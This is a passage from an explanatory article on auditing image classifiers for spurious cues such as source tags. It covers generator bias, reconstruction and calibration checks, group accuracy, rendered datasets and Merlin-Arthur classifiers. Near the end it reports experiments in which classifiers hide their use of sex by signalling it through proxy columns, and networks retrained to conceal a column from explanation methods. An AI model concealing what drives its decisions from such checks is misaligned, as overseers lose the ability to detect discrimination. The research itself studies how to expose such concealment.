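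The human check helps separate the classifiers' errors from the GAN's. SightEngine, a commercial classifier, got the gender wrong in 2.84% of generated faces. Even a flawless classifier would apparently have disagreed with the requested gender in about 1.75%, so much of SightEngine's error rate could come from the GAN. IBM's software got the gender wrong in 20.0% of Northeast Asian faces, a rate that the GAN's measured errors cannot explain.

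However, the judges rated only gender and quality, so they did not verify the four groups. Balancing two labels also leaves other correlations in the data. For example, every picture in the White group showed an Australian, so the GAN could have associated that group with any feature common in photographs of Australian celebrities.

Retraining a large generator on balanced data is expensive. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, instead adjust an existing diffusion model. Their method gives each training example the weight

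$$w = \frac{P(\text{label})}{P(\text{label} \mid \text{attribute})}.$$

In the horse collection, an untagged horse would get a weight of $0.5/0.05 = 10$ and a tagged horse $0.5/0.95 \approx 0.53$. Tagged and untagged horses would then have the same total weight.

Using this method to make a second inpainter is still a proposal, since Sakurai and Yamanishi tested it on artificial data, law-school records and online comments, not photographs. The method also needs a label for the attribute and at least some examples of every combination of attribute and class, so it can't remove a cue that nobody has noticed or one that every horse photograph contains.

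### When different data carry the same bias

If the two maps agree, the auditor still cannot rule out a shared bias, because separate collections can contain the same link. The best evidence concerns gender. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, gave five models 3,217 descriptions that did not mention gender, such as a person doing an everyday activity, and analysed 2,293,295 of the resulting images.

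The five models produced similar proportions of men and women. On average, women made up about 3% of the people in pictures of mowing and 9% in pictures of gaming, but 88% in pictures of baby care. Suppose a classifier recognised mowing only by the presence of a man. If an inpainter replaced him with men and women in the same proportions, removing him would lower the score by only about 0.03 on average, and switching to another of the models would probably make little difference. The agreement would be more impressive if the models were unrelated, but two were versions of Flux and three of Stable Diffusion.

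Girrbach and colleagues also cropped the images to each person before using another model to identify the gender, so that the background could not influence the answer. The same precaution would help in the cue-redrawing check, where an auditor should have a model judge only the filled patch, because a model given the whole horse might report a tag that isn't there.

Newer models have improved unevenly. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark of eight text-to-image models, reports that gender bias has decreased but racial bias persists, and that three debiasing methods had limited effect. A long list of models also doesn't guarantee that they are independent. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) counted about 56,240 text-to-image models on the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository. Many models there are fine-tuned versions of existing ones, so two of them may share most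 of their training.

These studies measured how generators depict people and their belongings, not whether they put ships on water. Still, photographs from almost any source show ships on water, so a general-purpose inpainter should have learned that link too. But an inpainter that had never seen the source tag would probably fill the corner with grass, and the tag-only classifier's score would fall to 0. Changing the generator is therefore more promising for a link specific to one collection than for one that holds nearly everywhere.

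The auditor could try to break such a link with a written instruction, for example by asking for dry land around the ship. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) warns that diffusion models often fail when a prompt contradicts correlations in their training data. The auditor would therefore have to look at the fills to check that the water is gone.

### Scoring the reconstruction

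When a method redraws the whole image, the auditor can also pass a photograph through the generator without asking for any change, then compare the classifier's scores on the original and the copy. A large difference means the explanation starts from a picture that the classifier already treats differently from the original.

Cohen and colleagues checked the autoencoder behind Latent Shift by comparing classifiers' scores for chest X-rays before and after reconstruction. They used 500 X-rays for each combination of classifier, disease and label. On average, reconstruction lowered the score by 0.12 for X-rays with the disease and by 0.04 for those without it. They conclude that the autoencoder seems to remove some of the features that produce high scores.

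The averages hide a large difference between classifiers. The table shows mean scores for effusion (fluid around the lung) and the gap between X-rays with and without it.

| Classifier | Originals: with / without effusion | Gap | Reconstructions: with / without effusion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRV-all | 0.55 / 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.45 / 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Trained on MIMIC-CXR | 0.60 / 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.48 / 0.26 | 0.22 |
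| JF Healthcare | 0.54 / 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.32 / 0.22 | 0.10 |

Across all the diseases tested, the gap between the scores of sick and healthy patients shrank by about a quarter for the first two classifiers and by nearly three quarters for JF Healthcare's. Latent Shift therefore explained JF Healthcare's classifier using images on which its scores hardly separated the two groups. Perhaps the classifier relied on fine detail that the autoencoder lost. But that alone does not explain why its scores for healthy patients rose. The autoencoder may have added something that looked like disease, or blurring may have moved all the scores towards the middle.

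JF Healthcare's classifier was also the only one whose training data did not overlap with the autoencoder's. Three classifiers are too few to establish a pattern, but the result suggests that a generator trained on different data from the classifier's may avoid the shared bias and still lose details that the classifier needs.

A drop in score can also come from traces that the generator leaves in its images. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, point out that a classifier can learn to use these traces as a cue when synthetic images are added to its training data. In their example, most waterbird photographs show water and most landbird photographs show land, so generated images of landbirds on water are added to balance the data. The classifier can then learn that water means "landbird" in a generated image but "waterbird" in a photograph. Reconstructing a photograph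 of a waterbird on water with the generator could therefore change the classifier's answer to "landbird" without visibly changing the bird or the water. The same could happen to a classifier repaired with counterfactual images.

*GRAIL* reports a similar gap, the part of the classifier's score that disappears when the program rebuilds a signal from its named features. The paper treats a large gap as a sign that the generator's output is unlike real data. It then adds a component that restores the lost detail. This makes the gap zero by design, so a zero gap after the correction is no evidence that the generator is good.

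Shared bias can also pass the reconstruction check. An autoencoder that has seen many tagged horses may copy the tag perfectly, so the tag-only classifier's score stays at 1. Images that conflict with the bias, such as horses without tags, make a harder test. If the autoencoder adds a tag to an untagged horse, the score rises from 0 to 1. This version of the check is a proposal, and it requires some images of untagged horses. For a diffusion model, the auditor would add the usual noise and remove it with the classifier's guidance switched off.

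### Testing the generator's predictions

*GRAIL* checks calibration by hiding known stretches of signal and comparing them with the predictions of its generator, a Gaussian process. If the generator gives a value a 30% chance of falling below some level, about 30% of real values in such cases should fall below it. The calibration error is the largest difference between the predicted and actual shares across all probabilities.

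When the program was given the start and end of each region, the error was 0.233 for heartbeats and 0.387 for artificial signals. When it had to find the boundaries itself, the errors were 0.269 and 0.397. An error of 0.233 means that, for some level, the predicted share of values below it was wrong by 23 percentage points. For example, the generator might have predicted 30% when the real share was 53%.

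These measurements don't fully support the paper's claim that the fit is poor exactly where the explanations are most faithful. They cover only two of the six families of data, and those two ranked second and fourth on *GRAIL*'s main faithfulness score. The results do show that an explanation can score well for faithfulness while its generator misjudges how much the missing content could vary. This matters for shared bias because a generator that underestimates the variation will seldom produce the exceptions that reveal a cue.

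*GRAIL* calculated these errors only for the Gaussian process, because its other generators do not supply the probabilities that the calculation needs. Most image generators have the same limitation. For a yes-or-no feature such as the tag, an auditor could instead hide the corner in photographs that the generator has not seen, count how many fills contain a tag, and compare that share with the share in the originals. This check would catch an inpainter that paints a tag on every horse when only 95% have one, but catching an inpainter that matches the 95% would require photographs from another collection.

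### Randomising the classifier's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed the best-known check on saliency maps, which changes the classifier instead of the generator. It replaces the classifier's learned weights with random ones, either all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in a single layer, and then makes the map again. A map that barely changes does not depend much on what the classifier learned.

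Cohen and colleagues ran the cumulative version on 40 X-rays, starting with the layers nearest the output. They measured how well the pixel ranking in each new map agreed with the original. Agreement fell faster for Latent Shift than for the three gradient methods tested alongside it. Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed similar even after they had randomised much of the network.

This result shows that Latent Shift's maps depend on the classifier, but not that they depend on it correctly. Randomising the classifier's weights does not change the decoder. In the earlier example, where one number in the code controlled both a collapsed lung and a chest tube, a random classifier would shift that number by a different amount, but the lung's edge would still move twice as much as the tube. The map could therefore look completely different and still contain the misleading link between the lung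 and the tube.

An inpainting method can pass this test for the same reason. Randomising the tag-only classifier will probably change its scores and the map. But the original map gave the tag an importance of only 0.05, because the inpainter had painted the tag back in.

The choice of pictures and task also affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built pictures that each contained a shape and a digit, and trained one classifier to recognise the shape and another the digit. On tasks like this, even Guided Backpropagation passed, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the answer and differed visibly from those of a random network.

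That design suggests a stricter test for explanations that use a generator, though it is also only a proposal. The auditor would train one classifier to recognise the tag and another to recognise the horse, then explain both with the same inpainter. In the earlier calculation, the biased generator gave these two classifiers Shapley values that differed by only 0.05, so the comparison would expose a fault that a test with random weights misses.

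## How can the classifier be checked without trusting a generator?

An auditor can avoid the generator's biases by testing the classifier on photographs that no model has altered. For example, the most direct way to check whether a classifier recognises horses by a source tag is to test it on real photographs of horses without the tag.

### Accuracy by group

To measure accuracy by group, an auditor sorts the test photographs by class and by whether they contain the suspected cue. If the class is horses and the cue is a tag, the four groups are horses with a tag, horses without one, and other pictures with and without one. Researchers usually report the mean of the four accuracies, called average group accuracy, and the lowest, called worst-group accuracy. In the earlier example, the tag-only classifier is right on 95% of test photographs, but its average group accuracy is 50% and its worst-group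 accuracy is 0.

A few photographs are enough to expose a shortcut this strong. If the auditor collected 20 photographs of untagged horses and the overall accuracy of 95% applied to them, the classifier would recognise about 19, but the tag-only classifier recognises none.

Twenty photographs can also expose many partial shortcuts. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would recognise 15 or fewer of the 20 in only about 3 samples out of 1,000. Detecting weaker shortcuts takes more photographs. A classifier that is 85% accurate on untagged horses would recognise 17 of the 20 on average, but one that is 95% accurate would recognise 17 or fewer about 8% of the time. With 200 photographs, the two classifiers would recognise 170 and 190 on average, so chance would rarely make one look like the other.

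Delzer and Bender measured how far the two kinds of accuracy can differ. They trained each classifier on 800 pictures, in which 98% of one class had the cue and 98% of the other did not. They then tested it on a much larger set with many more exceptions.

| Task | Cue | Accuracy on validation pictures with the same bias | Average group accuracy, test | Worst-group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
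| Smiling or not | bold or faint watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Tumour or healthy tissue | colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Bright or dark square | brightness of the background | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Blond hair or not | sex | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |

Random guessing would give an average group accuracy of 50%, so the first three classifiers had learned almost nothing except the cue. Delzer and Bender think the hair classifier did better because sex is harder to recognize from a face than a watermark is to spot, which makes it a less convenient shortcut.

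The auditor needs new pictures because a classifier can memorise the exceptions in its training set. The tissue classifier apparently did this. It was right on every training picture, including the eight exceptions in each class, so its worst-group accuracy on the training set was 100%.

The validation set was misleading too, because it held only two exceptions per class. The classifier got 198 of the 200 validation pictures right, and the published figures imply that the two it got wrong were the exceptions in one class. It got both exceptions in the other class right, so its average group accuracy was 75%, almost 20 points above the test result. Delzer and Bender had also kept the version of the classifier with the highest validation accuracy, which favours versions that happen to get the exceptions right.

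Those two mistakes suggest that looking through a classifier's errors could reveal a cue that nobody suspects. Every error of the tag-only classifier is either a horse without a tag or a picture of something else with one, so a person who looked at 20 of them would probably see the pattern. Real errors have other causes as well. The watermark classifier made 12 mistakes on its 200 validation pictures, and its scores imply that four of them were exceptions. A person could easily miss this pattern, even though exceptions made up a third of the mistakes and only 2% of the pictures.

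Software can help with the sorting. Delzer and Bender tried Spectral Relevance Analysis, which groups similar heatmaps and had revealed the four strategies for recognising horses. It failed to produce usable groups for four of their nine datasets. Some of the others needed so much tuning that Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have found the same groups.

Bender and colleagues add that heatmaps can miss a classifier's reliance on an object's size or the colours of a whole picture, and that they cannot highlight something that is absent. Accuracy by group does not have these limitations because it depends only on the classifier's answers.

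This check also works for any kind of classifier. Bender and colleagues applied it to UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue images, using images from the same two hospitals. A simple classifier built on UNI's features had an average group accuracy of 70.6%, compared with 55.3% for a network trained from scratch. Fine-tuning UNI on the biased images lowered its accuracy to 67.9%. Pretraining helped, but a classifier that scores 70.6% could still rely heavily on the colour cast.

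The main limit of group accuracy is that someone must either suspect the cue or have pictures in which the cue and the class don't appear together. Such pictures were easy to find for the real source tag, because most horse pictures in the ordinary PASCAL VOC test set had no tag.

### Pictures from another source

Testing a classifier on real images from another source can reveal that it relies on a correlation nobody had noticed. The best-known medical example is a 2018 study by Zech and co-workers of pneumonia detection across hospitals. According to Delzer and Bender, a network that appeared to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on marks specific to each hospital. The marks helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

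A hypothetical example shows how well such a network can score. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of X-rays, and 40% of the patients at one have pneumonia but only 4% at the other. A classifier that reads only the hospital's mark gives every X-ray from the first hospital the same high score and every X-ray from the second the same low one. Its AUC on the pooled X-rays is 0.76, although it ignores the lungs. Within either hospital, its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital would expose the shortcut without new data, if someone recorded where each X-ray came from.

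X-rays from a third hospital would have neither mark, so the classifier's accuracy would collapse. But accuracy could also drop because the new hospital uses different equipment, treats younger patients or defines the disease differently, and any of these could affect even a classifier that relies on the lungs. The auditor can narrow down the causes by comparing groups within the new data, such as patients with and without a chest tube.

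A biased classifier can also keep a steady score at a new hospital, because the X-rays there may contain the same cue, such as chest tubes in patients with collapsed lungs.

### Edits and rendered pictures

Untagged horses may differ from tagged ones in other ways, such as the photographer or the type of event. Editing a photograph removes that doubt because the comparison is between two versions of the same photograph. Cutting out the source tag and pasting it in settled the PASCAL VOC case without a generator.

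An edit can leave traces, such as a seam, that affect the score, so the auditor should also make a control edit. To test the effect of removing a tag, for instance, the auditor could cover it with a corner from an untagged photograph, then swap the corners of two untagged photographs in the same way. If the score falls equally in both cases, the seam is a more likely cause than removing the tag.

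Some cues can also be varied gradually. Delzer and Bender put a watermark on every face and linked its opacity to smiling. An auditor could raise the opacity in small steps on one face and record where the classifier's answer changes. A cue that surrounds the object, such as the sea around a ship, is much harder to edit.

Rendered pictures avoid seams because a graphics program draws each whole scene from a list of settings. The program can change one setting and leave the others alone, and it has no training data from which to learn a bias. For the Square dataset, where the brightness of the background is the spurious cue, Delzer and Bender rendered pictures for a grid of square and background brightnesses and plotted the classifier's outputs. The classifier separated the pictures almost entirely by the brightness of the background, when it should have separated them by the brightness of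 the square.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *FunnyBirds*, used the same idea with more complicated pictures. They rendered 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each with a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail on a common body. They varied the lighting and viewpoint and scattered random objects in the background.

The program can redraw a bird without its beak, so removing a part leaves no hole in the image to fill. Hesse and colleagues measure a part's importance by how far the classifier's score falls when the part is missing, and compare this with the importance that an explanation assigns to it. To test directly whether the classifier relies on the surroundings, they also remove the background objects one at a time and count how many of them lower the score by less than 5%.

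A bird without a beak would normally be an out-of-distribution input, so Hesse and colleagues included birds with missing parts in the training pictures. If several species share all the remaining parts, the training labels mark each of those species as equally correct.

They put "ground truth" in quotation marks when describing these measurements. Removing one part at a time assumes that the classifier handles each part separately, which it may not. This probably matters here, because the 50 species are a random sample from 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so few species differ in only one part. If a species loses its tail, there is about an 86% chance that its other four parts still identify it, and the chance is higher if it loses any other part instead. A perfect classifier would therefore usually remain certain whichever single part was missing, and every part would seem unimportant.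 Real networks make less complete use of the parts, so their scores can still fall when one is removed.

The larger drawback of rendered datasets is that they only test classifiers trained on rendered pictures. They can help show which explanation methods deserve trust, but not whether an existing horse detector relies on a tag. Hesse and colleagues found that adding real backgrounds and textured parts hardly changed their measurements, because the networks learned to ignore the extra detail. The simple pictures are therefore a reasonable choice for comparing methods, but this finding is not evidence about classifiers that are affected by such detail.

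### Training the classifier on hidden regions

The FunnyBirds networks could handle missing parts because their training images included them. The same approach works on photographs, without a renderer. During training, a program covers random regions of each photograph with a fixed marker, and the network learns to classify the image as well as it can from the rest. Covering a region later produces an input like those the network was trained on. The covered region doesn't need a realistic fill, because the network has learned to treat the marker as missing information.

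In 2022, Wäldchen, Pokutta and Huber trained networks to play Connect Four while randomly hiding the colours of pieces, then compared explanation methods by having them play against each other. A board game is a convenient test because a position has few squares and a good move has a clear value. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* cites the study for showing that a search over unrealistic inputs can create features that the original input lacked.

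Training on the horse collection this way would change the classifier as well as the explanation, because the network would have to recognise the horse itself whenever the corner was hidden. An ideal network would learn to return 1 when the horse is visible, 0.95 when only the tag is visible, and 0.5 when neither is. For a tagged horse, its Shapley values would be 0.275 for the horse and 0.225 for the tag.

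Conditional fills give exactly these values for a classifier that uses only the horse. The values are misleading in that case, because the classifier never uses the tag. They are faithful for the new network, which does output 0.95 when only the tag is visible. But an auditor who trains such a network learns nothing about the classifier that was already in use.

### Counterfactual images without a generator

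For classifiers already in use, Kelly and colleagues offer a way to make counterfactual images without training another model. Their method changes a medical image that the classifier calls healthy until the classifier calls it diseased:

1. For each image that the classifier calls diseased, a program named ReX looks for a small set of pixels that is enough to produce that answer. It divides the image into four parts, covers every combination of them with a fixed value (typically zero), and divides the parts that matter further.
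2. Given a healthy image, the method finds the most similar diseased one and lists the distinct pixel values in its small set.
3. It places a rectangle on the healthy image, either at the position of the other image's evidence or wherever a doctor chooses.
4. It moves each pixel in the rectangle towards the nearest value on the list, one step at a time, and runs the classifier after each step.
5. If the answer still has not changed once the image is a set distance from the original, it tries a larger rectangle. When the answer changes, it can smooth the edges of the edit.

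Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 skin photographs that existing classifiers had labelled negative. They report that it changed the classifiers' answers and that its edited images stayed closer to the originals than those made by methods with generators. The images are closer partly because the method edits one rectangle and copies the rest from the original.

The method gives up realism by design. Kelly and colleagues argue that an audit should expose cases where a small change with no medical meaning makes a classifier report a tumour. Users can choose the rectangle, so they can also test a specific suspicion, for example that the classifier reacts to a corner of the image.

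However, ReX covers parts of the image with a fixed value, which can distort its choice of pixels in the same way that black squares can distort a map. The method also copies pixel values but not their arrangement. This may be enough for a tumour that appears as a bright patch, but a source tag consists of letters. If each pixel in the corner takes the nearest value found in a tag, the corner will have a tag's colours but no text. A classifier that responds to the shape of the text might not react, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that it ignores tags.

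### Merlin, Arthur and Morgana

The main proposal of *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* is to build a classifier whose evidence is visible from the start. It borrows a set-up from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a limited checker questions a more powerful prover. The system has three parts, each of which can be a neural network:

- Arthur is the classifier. It sees only a small region of the picture and answers with a class or with "Don't know!".
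- Merlin selects a region that should lead Arthur to the correct class.
- Morgana selects a region that should lead Arthur to a wrong class.

Arthur receives no information about which of the two selected the region. When the system is in use, Merlin's region serves as the explanation because it is Arthur's only input.

Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a code. Suppose a collection has pictures of boats and pictures of islands, all containing sea and sky. Merlin could always select sea for boats and sky for islands. Arthur would be right every time, although neither region distinguishes the two classes. Morgana breaks the code by selecting the sky in a picture of a boat, which makes Arthur answer "island". Arthur's best response is to answer "Don't know!" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to select a piece of the boat instead.

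In the published version for images, Merlin and Morgana may each keep $k$ pixels, and a program sets the rest to a fixed or random value. Arthur trains on such images, so they are familiar inputs. Its training loss combines the errors it makes with each partner,

$$L = (1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{Merlin}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{Morgana}},$$

with $\gamma$ above 0.5 in most of the experiments, so that resisting Morgana counts for more.

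### What the bound guarantees

Two numbers measure how well the system works, and both can be computed on test pictures. *Completeness* is the share of pictures that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's region. *Soundness* is the share on which Morgana fails to make Arthur name the wrong class. The corresponding error rates, $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_s$, are each taken from the class where that rate is highest.

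The guarantee concerns the precision of Merlin's regions. To find a region's precision, take all the pictures that contain exactly that region and calculate what share of them belong to the class it is supposed to indicate. Let $Q$ be the average precision over all pictures. For two classes, the paper proves that

$$Q \ge 1 - \varepsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon_s/\alpha}{1 - \varepsilon_c + \kappa\,\varepsilon_s/(\alpha B)}.$$

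Here $B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, $\alpha$ compares Morgana's success with Merlin's, and $\kappa$ describes a property of the data explained below. When the classes are the same size and $\alpha = \kappa = 1$, error rates of 5% guarantee an average precision of at least 0.90.

Precision $Q$ also gives a lower bound on how much a region tells Arthur about the class. If $H$ is his uncertainty about the class before he sees anything, and $H_b(Q) = -Q\log_2 Q - (1-Q)\log_2(1-Q)$, a region reduces that uncertainty by at least $H - H_b(Q)$ bits on average. For two equally likely classes, $H$ is 1 bit, so a precision of 0.90 means Merlin's regions supply at least 0.53 bits. This bound doesn't require modelling what the rest of the picture might have looked like, the step where a generator could introduce its own bias.

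The bound depends on Morgana being a capable opponent. Morgana must succeed about as often as Merlin at finding the kind of region Merlin uses, though its search doesn't have to be perfect. If Morgana succeeds only half as often, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the guaranteed precision in the example falls to about 0.85. An outside auditor would therefore need a Morgana with as much computing power as the Merlin under inspection.

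### Fish and fruit

The factor $\kappa$, called asymmetric feature correlation, covers a case in which Merlin and Arthur can use a code that Morgana can rarely exploit. The paper's example has 14 pictures, seven in each class. In the first class, six pictures show one fish each and the seventh shows six pieces of fruit. In the second, six pictures show one piece of fruit each and the seventh shows all six fish.

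Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a piece of fruit for the second. Arthur is right on 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can exploit this code only on the two crowded ones, which makes both error rates one in seven. Yet each individual fish appears once in each class, so its precision is 0.5 and it carries no information about the class.

Here $\kappa$ is 6, because the fish are spread over six pictures in one class and concentrated in one picture in the other. The bound guarantees a precision of only 0.36, which is consistent with the true value of 0.5. In the earlier example with error rates of 5%, raising $\kappa$ from 1 to 6 would lower the guaranteed precision from 0.90 to 0.71 and the guaranteed information from 0.53 to 0.13 bits.

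Nobody knows how to calculate $\kappa$ for a large collection of photographs. The paper proves that $\kappa$ cannot exceed the number of possible regions in a picture, but this limit is too loose to be useful. If the regions are rectangles of a fixed size, there are about as many regions as pixels. For a 28 × 28 pixel digit, the limit would allow a $\kappa$ of about 784, which would push the bound in the example below zero.

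The paper assumes instead that $\kappa$ is small in practice. It argues that Merlin and Arthur would have to learn the code from training pictures and have it work on new ones, and that a quirk that is hard to find should also be hard to exploit. The numerical guarantee depends on this conjecture.

### Handwritten digits and hidden discrimination

The paper tested the bound on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, using the pairs 2 and 4, and 6 and 9. MNIST is simple enough for the same few pixels to recur in many pictures, so the precision can be measured directly. One region that Merlin selected from a 4 occurred in 13 pictures, all 4s, and one from a 2 occurred in 16 pictures, all 2s.

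The bound stayed below the measured precision in every setting, as it should if $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ do not invalidate it. It was close to the measured value when Merlin could show many pixels but dropped sharply when the regions were very small, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits. It was also looser when Merlin was a trained network and Morgana was an optimiser that could search each test picture afresh. These results support the assumption for two pairs of digits, and the paper recommends tests on other data. Such tests will be difficult on photographs, because a region that occurs only once has a measured precision of 100% whatever it shows.

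A second experiment used census records to test whether the system could hide discrimination. Arthur's task was to tell men from women, as a stand-in for an employer who hires only men. Merlin could show one column of each record and was penalised during training for showing the sex column.

When Morgana had no influence on Arthur's training, Merlin signalled sex in code by showing education for men and working hours for women. Once training required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to showing sex directly, despite the penalty. A heavier penalty made Merlin hide sex, and Arthur's accuracy then fell to 45%, so the discrimination stopped as well.

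For comparison, the paper describes ordinary networks retrained to hide the column from six common explanation methods. These networks still identified sex with more than 98% accuracy, and none of the methods highlighted the column strongly.

The experiment left out marital status and family relationship, which largely reveal a person's sex. With those columns restored and the heavier penalty in place, Arthur reached 71%, mostly by using the relationship column. The guarantee held, because that column carries information about sex. People still had to judge whether the column is an acceptable basis for a decision.

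### The source tag in a Merlin-Arthur classifier

The source tag poses the same difficulty. Suppose Arthur answers "horse" when shown a tag and "not a horse" when shown an empty corner. In the example collection, Merlin succeeds on 95% of the pictures in each class and Morgana on 5%. With $\kappa = \alpha = 1$, the bound guarantees a precision of at least 0.90, and the true precision is 0.95. By this measure the tag is excellent evidence, because it predicts horses in that collection.

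But Merlin has to show Arthur the tag, so a person who checks the selected regions sees a line of text on one horse photograph after another. No generator adds a new tag around a selected horse, and Arthur cannot use a tag that Merlin has left out. Even if Merlin usually selected the horse, Morgana's successes would reveal an Arthur that also accepted tags, because they would be tagged pictures of other things.

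These advantages apply only to a system trained this way from the beginning, so the method does not explain an existing horse detector. According to the paper, ordinary classifiers may also be easier to train and more accurate. The theory so far covers only two classes.

The paper extends its guarantee to biased data by subtracting, for each region, the difference between the region's precision in the collection and its precision in the world. For the tag, the precision is 0.95 in the collection and would be 0.50 in a place where tags and horses are unrelated, so the guarantee there weakens by 0.45. To measure that difference, an auditor needs real photographs from the place where people will use the classifier.
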